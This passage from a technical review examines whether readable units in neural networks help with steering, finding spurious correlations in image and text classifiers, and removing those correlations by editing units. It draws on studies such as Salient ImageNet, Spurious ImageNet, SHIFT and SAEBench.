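To isolate the effect of the features, Jørgensen and Hansen compared the selected features with random ones, using the original Neuronpedia descriptions for both. The selected features steered better, even without the output-score filter, so the procedure seems to find better features. However, a feature that closely matches a popular tag may also be easier for a language model to describe correctly, which would make the Neuronpedia descriptions more accurate for the selected features than for the random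 ones. Giving random features the best available tag would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

Wrong descriptions are common. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined individual features by hand and found many for which neither the activations on short texts nor the effect of steering matched the description. Some features did behave as described. For example, clamping the feature described as "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" at a high value consistently turned the model's output towards negative emotions, whatever the tone of the prompt.

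An interpretability score should detect such cases, because a description that fails to predict activations will score badly. The score could therefore have a more modest use in discarding features with wrong descriptions before looking for those that steer. Wang and colleagues tested only whether the top 10% of features are better than average, so their results do not rule out this use.

The matching procedure's success has limits. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned its settings using concept ratings after steering on one layer and seven of the eleven websites, so the procedure did not rely on activations alone. They held out a second layer and the other four websites to check that the settings carried over. They required at least 50 posts per tag, which favors popular topics. The same approach did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. On Gemma, they found that sparse and dense SAEs steered about equally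 well, whereas Wang and colleagues found that interpretability was most informative in sparse ones.

### Whether neurons chosen for steering are readable

Researchers can also reverse the question and ask whether people can make sense of units already used for steering. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* with "expert neurons", which come from a steering method that Suau and colleagues published in 2023.

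To find the experts for a concept such as "cat", they used 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 sentences about other things. They ranked the sentences by each neuron's activation and measured the ranking's average precision, which is 1 if all the cat sentences come first. A random ranking would score about 0.29, the share of cat sentences in the set. Neurons that scored above a threshold, usually 0.5, counted as experts. In the earlier work, changing the activations of such neurons had steered text towards the concept.

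They then compared the neurons with human ratings of how similar words are. For each of 1,000 pairs of words, they measured the overlap between the two words' sets of expert neurons, as a share of all the neurons in either set. The rank correlation between this overlap and the human ratings was 0.70 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and 0.79 for the largest (12 billion). The correlation between human raters was 0.84. Word embeddings from the models' final layer, which represent each word as a list of numbers, reached a correlation of at most 0.25 with the human ratings.

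The expert neurons also reflected some familiar categories. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts for all four of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 10% in two baselines. The final version of the paper, *ExpertLens* by Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), reports that expert neurons match human judgments better than sentence embeddings and SAE features do.

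The title of the final version calls such features "highly interpretable", but the experiments show only that sets of neurons overlap in a way that matches human ideas of similarity. They don't score the interpretability of each neuron. A neuron in a set could still be polysemantic, responding to cats, legal terms and several other things. Agreement with people was highest at the lowest threshold, which admits many weak detectors. Some of the overlap may also come from the sentences used, since text about cats often mentions dogs.

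Researchers found expert neurons much as Jørgensen and Hansen selected their features. Both started with a concept, collected labelled text, and looked for units that were active on it. Interpretability scoring works in the opposite direction, starting with a unit and testing whether any description fits it. A unit that responds to the symbol for pi can get a perfect score, but it does not help someone who wants the model to write about cats.

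## Finding spurious correlations by inspecting units

Interpretability scores should be more useful for finding spurious correlations than for steering, because they measure how easy it is to work out what a unit responds to. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a misleading cue often can't name the cue, so they have to inspect the units and work out what each one responds to. Steering starts with a known concept and requires finding a unit for it.

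A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Classifiers learn such links because doing so helps them predict the training labels. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a skin-cancer classifier with nearly 100% accuracy that was found to be sensitive to surgical markings, which are common in photographs of suspicious lesions.

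### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers often study spurious correlations with the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of the images right. Only about 55 of the roughly 1,100 waterbirds are on land, so the classifier has few examples from which to learn not to rely on the background.

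The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Suppose a classifier gets these invented results on 1,000 new images in the same proportions:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 722 | 715 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 38 | 30 | 79% |
| Waterbird on water | 228 | 217 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 12 | 6 | 50% |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 96.8%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, is 50%, no better than random guessing. Twelve images give a very uncertain estimate, so the real test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds five times. On average, it correctly classified 99.6% of the landbirds on land but only 72.9% of the waterbirds on land.

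Worst-group accuracy can only reveal a cue that someone has already labelled. Nobody has labelled every ImageNet picture for graffiti or bird feeders, so researchers inspect units to find such cues.

### The procedure

Most of the published methods follow some version of these steps:

1. Choose a class, such as "hummingbird".
2. Rank the units by how much they contribute to the model's output for that class.
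3. Look at the top-activating examples of the highest-ranked units, usually only among images of the class.
4. Judge whether each unit responds to a core cue, such as wings, or a spurious one, such as a bird feeder.
5. Find images that show the cue without the object, and check whether the model still predicts the class.

The ranking is easy in the last layer before the output. There the network computes its score for class $k$ as

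$$\ell_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, a_j(x) + b_k,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight from that unit to the class, and $b_k$ is a constant. Unit $j$ therefore contributes exactly $w_{kj}\,a_j(x)$. Averaging this over the images that the model assigns to the class gives the unit's importance:

$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar a_j$$

This ranking depends on the outgoing weights, which interpretability scores don't use. In earlier layers, the contribution has no such simple formula, so researchers have to estimate it by attribution.

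### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, applied the first four steps to the 232 ImageNet classes on which several models had been most or least accurate. They inspected a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its input, because earlier work had found the neurons of such robust networks easier to interpret. For each class, they selected the five most important of the 2,048 neurons in the network's last hidden layer.

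For each of the resulting 1,160 pairs of neuron and class, five workers on Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heat maps of where it responded, and copies of the images altered to activate it more strongly. The workers also saw a definition of the class and sample photographs. They decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 160 pairs (14%) from 93 classes spurious, including all five for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

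Each judgment was based on only five images, so Singla and Feizi tested whether it applied to more. For each spurious neuron, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers said that the neuron responded to the same thing in both sets.

They tested whether the cues mattered by adding noise to the parts of the image that the neurons responded to. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise over any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered that by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all the classes, however, noise in spurious regions lowered the accuracy of the four standard networks they tested about as much as noise in core regions did.

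The neurons came from the robust network, but the noise test used other networks. Cues found in one network evidently affect others, probably because they were all trained on the same photographs. But this approach would miss a cue that only the network of interest had learned.

The workers found more spurious neurons in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so a longer list would probably have included more of them. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may not work for cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

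### Cues that the top neurons miss

A bird feeder is fully visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures and partly visible in another 15%. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) examined the five most important neurons for "hummingbird" in a robust ResNet-50. All five showed similar images, and none revealed the feeder.

Ranking neurons by average contribution is likely to miss those that have a large effect in only a small share of images. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the class score in 15% of the images and nothing in the rest, while another adds 1 in every image. The first averages 0.6 and the second averages 1, so the second ranks higher, although the first has four times the effect when it is active.

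Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for directions along which the contributions vary most within a class. For each image they listed the contributions $\psi_k(x)$, whose $j$-th entry is $w_{kj}\,a_j(x)$, and applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in order of variance. Each direction contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Bigl(\sum_j v_{lj}\Bigr)\; v_l\cdot\bigl(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\bigr)$$

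to the class score, and these contributions add up to the whole score apart from a constant. Because the directions are perpendicular, they tend to pick out different groups of images. One of the first five for "hummingbird" was the bird feeder.

For each class, they took the 128 directions with the most variance. Starting from a plain grey image, they generated a picture that maximized each direction's contribution. They kept the ten directions whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. A researcher then marked a direction as spurious if its picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five top training images all showed the same thing, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious directions remained, in 233 classes.

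They also carried out the fifth step, which makes their evidence stronger than Singla and Feizi's. They searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages, and in some cases Flickr, for pictures that contained the cue but not the object. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders with no birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

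People also use context to recognise things, so Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful only if it can trigger the class by itself. They distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, a feeder makes the classifier predict "hummingbird" for pictures that belong to no ImageNet class. This barely lowers accuracy on the ordinary test set, so nobody notices until the model is in use. In the second, the classifier mistakes some fountains for fireboats because jets of water appear with both but more often with fireboats.

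The researchers turned 100 of the cues into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each that show the cue but not the class object. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a real image of the class a higher score for that class than it gives a cue-only image. A perfect classifier would get 1. Classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet data had average AUCs between 0.63 and 0.88, and those with larger training sets mostly averaged around 0.9. These figures don't show how often the cues cause errors in practice, because the researchers kept an image only if at least two of their four classifiers had misclassified it.

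### Starting from the model's mistakes

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, begin with images that the model has misclassified. For each one, they look for the smallest change $\omega$ to the last layer's activations $a(x)$ that would produce the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathcal L\bigl(a(x)+\omega,\; y\bigr) + 0.1\,\lVert\omega\rVert_1 + 0.01\,\lVert\omega\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual training loss, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The first penalty keeps most entries of $\omega$ at zero, so only a few neurons change. A positive entry means the neuron was not active enough for the correct class, and a negative entry means it was too active. For each mistake, they record the five neurons with the largest role, then rank neurons by how often each appears across all mistakes.

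They then generate pictures of what each neuron responds to within a particular class, which helps with polysemantic neurons. One neuron in a ResNet-18 responds to long diagonal lines, sets of round holes and animal faces, and a single generated picture mixes all three. Requiring the picture to also look like a fireboat, or like a Maltese dog, separates these features. In a survey, eight computer-vision practitioners preferred these pictures to two alternatives 80% of the time. The survey asked which picture was easiest to understand, but did not test whether people understood the neuron correctly.

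On Waterbirds, Ju and colleagues viewed pictures for 30 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons and selected six whose pictures showed water or forest. They already knew which cue to expect, so their finding on Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs, is more convincing. There, they found a neuron for "sweet pea" that responded to a watermark on the training images. They didn't report a test with watermarked images of other things.

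Singla and Feizi had rejected an earlier approach that starts from a model's mistakes, because it only works if the model makes some. If a spurious cue is present in every test image of a class, the model can classify them all correctly by relying on it, and there will be no errors to explain.

### Inspecting SAE features

SAEs provide many more units to inspect, and they can do so in every layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained SAEs on 11 layers of a vision transformer. For a given image, the researchers worked backwards from the output and kept the three features in each layer with the largest estimated contributions. They tried this with one image for each of seven ImageNet classes with spurious cues reported by Neuhaus and colleagues, and found a feature for the cue every time. For "freight car", the three features in the next-to-last of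 these layers responded to graffiti, containers and wheels. Ablating the spurious features made the model less reliant on the cues, which confirms that it was using them.

This is strong evidence that such features exist and that a person can find them among about 33 candidates. It is weaker evidence that a person could discover cues they didn't already know about, because the researchers knew the seven cues and chose images that contained them. A user who didn't know that graffiti was a problem might read the same list and see nothing wrong with a freight-car classifier that responds to graffiti. The study also doesn't report how often the method would flag a harmless feature in classes without a known cue.

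*BlueGlass* (2025) examined the 64 top-activating examples of each SAE feature in Grounding DINO, an object detection network. One feature was strongly active on regions containing hands, and the paper suggested that the network might use hands as a shortcut. This remains a hypothesis, because the paper didn't report the feature's contribution to the output or a test with hands alone.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to automate the judgment about which cues are spurious. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the activations entering one layer's processing and learns to predict what that layer and later ones will add. Its fixed weights show how strongly one feature can influence another:

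$$w_{s\to t} = \Bigl(\sum_{l} d_{s,l}\Bigr)\cdot e_t$$

Here $d_{s,l}$ is the direction that feature $s$ writes into layer $l$, $e_t$ is the direction that feature $t$ reads, and the sum covers the layers between the two features. Chen and colleagues multiply this weight by how often the features are active together in the data.

One way to find spurious cues is to pick the feature with the most influence on a class and look at the features that feed into it. A feature with a large weight counts as core if it is usually active on images of the class, and as spurious if it is rarely active on them. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this procedure picked out graffiti and bird feeders as spurious cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird", respectively.

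The weights do reflect something the model uses. Ablating the ten features with the largest adjusted weights for a class reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 50 classes from 60% to 22%. Choosing the features by raw weight, without the adjustment for joint activity, reduced it only to 48%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which unrelated features that are almost never active together can have large raw weights. This is close to their definition of a spurious cue, so an unrelated pair that survived the adjustment would look like one.

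The rule would also fail for the cue in Waterbirds. Water appears in 95% of the training images of waterbirds, so a water feature would be active on most of them and the rule would count it as core. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining images of the class from three datasets, which helps only if the cue is less common in the other two. They show results for only two classes, both with cues that earlier work had already found. A person also still has to look at the flagged features to identify them.

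### Spurious, core and mixed neurons

All of these methods work best if a unit responds to only the object or only the misleading cue. Le and colleagues found that some neurons in a skin lesion classifier respond to both. Nearly half of the benign images in its training data showed coloured patches on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones did, so a patch was a reliable but medically meaningless sign that a lesion was benign.

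They first retrained the last layer on a small set of images in which patches were equally common in both classes, using a method that can set weights to zero. This removed 96% of the connections (65% on Waterbirds). They then looked at heat maps for individual neurons. Some neurons that had lost their connection responded to patches or to the edges of the image and largely ignored the lesion. Some that had kept a strong connection responded only to the lesion. Others with a connection responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one.

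A mixed neuron like this can easily mislead an inspector, because it looks like a lesion detector if its top-activating examples happen to contain no patches. Le and colleagues show only a few examples, all from skin images, and warn against applying the result to other datasets. They also say that the heat maps may be inaccurate.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a cleaner division between neurons. They trained small networks on artificial lists of +1s and −1s. One group of entries determined the label, and a simpler rule applied to a different group agreed with the label in 90% of cases. The neurons split into two sets, one for each group of entries. The split may be clean because the two groups have no entries in common, whereas a lesion and a patch in a photograph can share colours and edges.

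Qiu and colleagues also found that the neurons for the spurious cue and their weights to the output persisted after the network had learned the core cue well. A substantial weight on a spurious unit therefore doesn't prove that the unit still causes mistakes, which is another reason to test the model on images that contain only the spurious cue.

### What an interpretability score can add

None of these studies used an interpretability score to choose which units to inspect. Chen and colleagues came closest, using a monosemanticity score to choose their transcoder's settings. They needed the score because larger dictionaries and more active features improved reconstruction but made features less readable. They settled on 6,144 features per layer.

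A score could shorten the list of units by removing those that nobody could make sense of. This saves more time when the list is longer. Neuhaus and colleagues had already cut thousands of units per class to ten by ranking them by contribution. They spent about 4.5 seconds on each direction, so halving their list would have saved only about six hours over the whole of ImageNet. The saving would be greater for someone who wanted to look through a whole SAE dictionary without choosing a class first.

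A unit's interpretability score can't be used to identify it as spurious, because the score depends only on what activates the unit, whereas a cue is spurious in relation to a class. For example, a water detector is a spurious unit for "drake" but a core unit for "lakeside". Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a network with 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes has to reuse neurons, and that the same neuron can count as core for one class and spurious for another. A person has to judge whether a unit is spurious for a given class, even with tools such as SemanticLens that attach text labels to units automatically.

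A unit that detects watermarks would probably do very well in the human test, because people would notice that all the positive examples share the watermark. It might do worse on the MIS, which compares whole images. DreamSim may rate two photographs of different scenes as dissimilar even if both have a small watermark in the corner. A background such as water or forest fills much more of the picture, so it is more likely to affect the MIS. If so, filtering by the MIS would tend to keep units that detect backgrounds and discard those that detect small cues.

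Filtering could also discard mixed and polysemantic neurons, which may respond to the spurious cue. The neuron that responds to diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces would probably get a low score, yet Ju and colleagues could make sense of it one class at a time. Singla and Feizi also showed workers only images that the model had assigned to the class being inspected. The MIS takes its examples from all classes, so a unit that is clear within one class would get a lower score if its activity in other classes is confusing. Calculating the score separately for each class would avoid this, but a class with about 1,300 training images would leave fewer clear extremes to compare.

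Filtering might also affect some layers more than others. In the residual replacement study, people rated SAE features in the middle layers as less interpretable than those in the early and late layers. A fixed interpretability threshold would therefore remove more features from the middle layers, whether or not those layers carry fewer spurious cues.

It would be safer to rank units by contribution and use the score to decide how closely to look at each one. A unit with a large contribution and a low score is worth examining for longer and with more images, because a quick look won't show how it affects the output.

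### When nobody has labelled the cue

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority after SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied that the disappointing results all came from tasks where someone had named the concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text is about dogs. Many methods can use a concept that a person supplies, but far fewer can list concepts that nobody has thought of, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs do this well.

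They cite work that used SAE features to find which properties of a headline predict how many readers it attracts, and which properties of a speech in Congress predict the speaker's party. They suggest using SAEs in the same way to find spurious correlations in models that predict health outcomes, but they don't report a test of this.

The work on images supports their general argument better than it supports SAEs. Neuhaus and colleagues applied principal component analysis, rather than an SAE, to a robust network. They found hundreds of cues that nobody had labelled and confirmed many of them on real photographs. The SAE and transcoder studies have mostly found the same cues again.

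Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, took a different position in reply to the Google DeepMind results. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated, and said he was not sure that it helps to discover spurious correlations. He saw more value in cases where people know about a spurious cue but have no data that separates it from the label. For example, if every waterbird in the available photographs is on water, labelling the backgrounds would not help, because the background and bird labels would always agree. But a person could still inspect the units, recognise those that respond to water and disable them.

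Readable units are essential for this because the person has no other information, so an interpretability score might be more useful here than in open-ended discovery. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, because the effort of interpreting a model could go into collecting better data instead. That seems right for birds, which anyone can photograph on land, but less so for rare diseases.

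When suitable labels exist, simpler methods are hard to improve on. One such method is the linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in a model's activations from labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE-based probes with ordinary ones on language-model activations, including cases with little data, noisy labels or a shift between training and test data. SAE-based probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also initially looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but simple baselines gave similar results.

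Peng and colleagues attribute the results on detecting concepts to the information that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out. A probe that reads the original activations can still use that information.

Marks thought the result on spurious correlations was evidence against SAEs more than against interpretability in general, because using a probe to find a cue is arguably interpretability too. A probe is a fixed direction, so a researcher can look at its top-activating examples as they would for a neuron. Training a probe also requires only the labels of the original task, which were already needed to train any supervised classifier.

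Spurious correlations can also be found without inspecting units or using the other usual interpretability methods. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removes one patch of an image at a time and measures how the prediction changes. If the patches that matter most lie outside a box drawn around the object, the model is probably relying on something other than the object. This method requires boxes but no labels for the cue, and Kang applied it to ImageNet on a large scale. Networks with the same architecture differed considerably in their reliance on spurious cues, depending on how they had been trained. The method locates the cue in each image, but someone still has to compare many images to notice that the important patches all contain, say, a bird feeder. With a unit that responds to feeders, those images would already be grouped by their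 high activations.

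## Removing a spurious cue by editing units

A person who finds that a bird classifier has a unit for water can turn the unit off, disconnect it from one class, or train a new last layer that doesn't use it. They can also keep every unit and retrain the last layer on images where the background doesn't predict the type of bird.

### What each edit changes

Ablating unit $j$ in the last layer removes its contribution, $w_{kj}\,a_j(x)$, from the score of every class $k$. Setting the single weight $w_{kj}$ to zero removes it for one class only, which is safer if other classes depend on the unit. Either edit also subtracts $w_{kj}\,\bar a_j$ from the average score of class $k$. Adding that amount to the constant $b_k$ corrects for this, and has the same effect as fixing the unit at its average activation.

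| Edit | Labels needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the unit | None for the cue | Every class loses whatever else the unit carried |
| Cut its weight to one class | None for the cue | Other units may carry the same cue |
| Retrain the last layer without the unit | Class labels | The new layer can learn the cue from other units |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | Class and cue labels for a small set | Impossible if the cue and the class always agree |

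The first three edits usually require someone to recognise what the unit responds to. The last edit doesn't require this, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether readable units help.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call the last method deep feature reweighting. They train a network as usual, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small set that has equal numbers of examples from each combination of class and cue. A penalty on the size of the new layer's weights sets many of them to zero. They repeat the retraining with ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

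The method works because the network has usually already learned the core cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but about 94% on birds against a plain grey background. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

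These are their results on four datasets. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic.

| Dataset and cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
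| CivilComments: mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls because the averages use the proportions of the training data, where the cue really does help.

The drawback was larger for the skin-lesion classifier that Le and colleagues studied. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a coloured patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one where the original model did worst, so their main result leaves out this drop. By the usual definition, which uses each model's own worst group, worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, not 21.

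*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes NeuronTune, a related method that needs no cue labels. It finds the units that have high values when the model misclassifies an example, removes them, and fits a new last layer, so nobody has to interpret the units. Researchers who know the cue can also change the training images. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on images with generated backgrounds reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, about the same as deep feature reweighting.

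By contrast, Joseph and colleagues ablated SAE features in CLIP and improved its Waterbirds result by only about two points, without harming overall accuracy. CLIP was not trained on the task, so the comparison is rough, but editing units has a strong baseline to match when balanced data exist.

### Removing units that a person recognises

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example of editing by description. It introduced MILAN, a tool that writes a short description of each neuron in a vision network. The researchers trained an image classifier on pictures with added text that revealed the class, then deleted neurons whose descriptions mentioned text. The classifier became more accurate on images with misleading text.

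If a neuron's description is wrong, the researcher deletes the wrong neuron. An automated interpretability score could help researchers spot doubtful descriptions.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested editing in a case where deep feature reweighting is impossible because the cue and the class agree in every training example. The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, while the test set had equal numbers of people from each of the four combinations of gender and profession.

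A classifier was trained on top of the small language model Pythia-70M. On the test set, its answers matched people's professions 61.9% of the time and their genders 87.4%, so it had mostly learned to tell men from women. A classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time.

Their method, called SHIFT, uses SAEs throughout the language model. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier and kept the 67 features with large effects. For each one, they looked at the text that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and ablated them.

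| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

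Human judgment did as well as balanced labels on overall accuracy and better on the worst group. Retraining on the same biased data then helped further, probably because most of the information about gender was gone and the classifier had to rely on profession. The final classifier was within three points of one trained on balanced data.

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced labels to choose the neurons, ablating them worked much worse than ablating features. This is good evidence that readable units can make a useful edit possible when no balanced data exist, which is the situation where Sam Marks, the paper's first author, later saw the most value for interpretability.

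This result is weaker evidence that an interpretability score is useful. Attribution had already cut the list to 67 features, few enough for one person to read. In a separate experiment on grammar, crowdworkers rated the features that attribution selected as more interpretable than random ones, so filtering by a score would have removed fewer unreadable features. Marks and colleagues also did the judging themselves, and they knew that gender was the cue because they had designed the task.

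The task may also have been easier than it looks. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and found that ablating features in the embedding layer alone raised profession accuracy from 59% to 86%, compared with 88% for features throughout the model. The embedding layer represents each token without its context, so much of the gender cue probably came from individual words such as "she". Deleting those words from the biographies might have achieved a similar result.

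### Spurious correlation removal as a test

To compare SAEs using SHIFT, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose the features with the largest effects on a biased classifier and asked Claude to rate how strongly each was related to the concepts in the task, from 0 to 4. They then ablated only the features Claude rated as unrelated to the intended class.

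They also tried selecting features without the judge. They trained a linear probe to detect the cue and gave each feature $j$ the score

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot p)\,(\bar c_j^{\,+} - \bar c_j^{\,-}),$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction, $p$ is the probe's list of weights, and $\bar c_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar c_j^{\,-}$ are the feature's average activations with and without the cue. A feature gets a large score if it pushes the probe strongly and is active much more often, or more strongly, when the cue is present.

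This is the closest any of these studies came to testing an interpretability filter. Across SAEs, results before and after applying the language model's filter correlated at 0.81, so the filter changed the ranking of SAEs only moderately. The language model judged most of the features selected by the cue probe to be interpretable. But it rated only whether a feature was related to certain concepts, which is a lower standard than predicting the feature's activations. It also agreed only modestly with the researchers' own labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

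Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the version without a judge part of a standard set of tests for SAEs, under the name spurious correlation removal. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended label, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label, all measured on balanced test data. A score of 0 means ablation recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means it recovered all of it. With the numbers from Marks and colleagues, ablating units chosen by human judgment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and ablating neurons would score 0.44.

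SHIFT's main advantage is that it doesn't need labels for the cue, but the automated test loses this because its probe does need them. The test measures whether an SAE keeps a cue in a few separate features, not whether a person could find those features. The intended label can also change. In the 2024 experiments with Gemma-2-2B, the biased classifier relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues had to ablate the profession features to make it classify gender.

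SAEBench directly compares interpretability scores with removal scores. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 65,000, automated interpretability scores generally rose, but removal scores fell for most types of SAE. They suggest that larger dictionaries split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Each narrow feature is easier to describe, but removing the whole cue requires finding them all. Removal scores still fell when they varied the number of ablated features, so ablating a smaller share of the dictionary does not fully explain the drop. Matryoshka SAEs, which also learn broad features, improved on both measures.

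However, the removal test may be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known directions and compared them with a perfect SAE that used the true directions and activations. With ten features ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between the removal score and how well an SAE recovered the true directions was 0.65 with ten features ablated, but −0.64 with 500.

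One possible reason is that a perfect SAE stores a simple cue in one feature. Ablating ten features would then remove nine others that the classifier might need. An SAE could therefore separate the cue well and still score low because the test removed too many features.

Chanin also found that the score with ten features ablated fell during training for two of four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin advises against using the test, but some papers still use it, including *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). The comparison of dictionary sizes is therefore only suggestive. The criticism does not affect the original SHIFT result, which rests on a classifier's accuracy, not on a ranking of SAEs.

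### Neurons that look at the background

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested whether removing ordinary neurons can remove the background cue in Waterbirds. They trained a linear classifier on the outputs of three networks pretrained on other images, leaving the networks themselves unchanged.

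For each neuron, they used attribution to estimate how much every pixel affected its activation. A segmentation program outlined the birds. They then ranked neuron $i$ by

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left(\bar A_i^{\text{bird}}(x) - \bar A_i^{\text{background}}(x)\right),$$

where $X$ is the training set and the two terms are the average sizes of the attributions inside and outside the outline. A high value means that the neuron depends mainly on the bird. The ranking needs an outline for each bird but no labels for the backgrounds.

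In a ResNet-50, keeping only the 50 highest-ranked of its 2,048 neurons clearly improved worst-group accuracy. Keeping 100 raised it from 60.2% to 67.7% and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%. The improvement lasted up to about 260 neurons. RegNetY also improved, but keeping the highest-ranked neurons made the results worse in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

A random rotation helps explain the difference. Darbinyan and colleagues multiplied each network's output by a random rotation matrix, which keeps all the information but makes every new unit a blend of the original neurons. A linear classifier that uses all the units can do as well as before. If choosing units still worked after the rotation, the original neurons would not be special.

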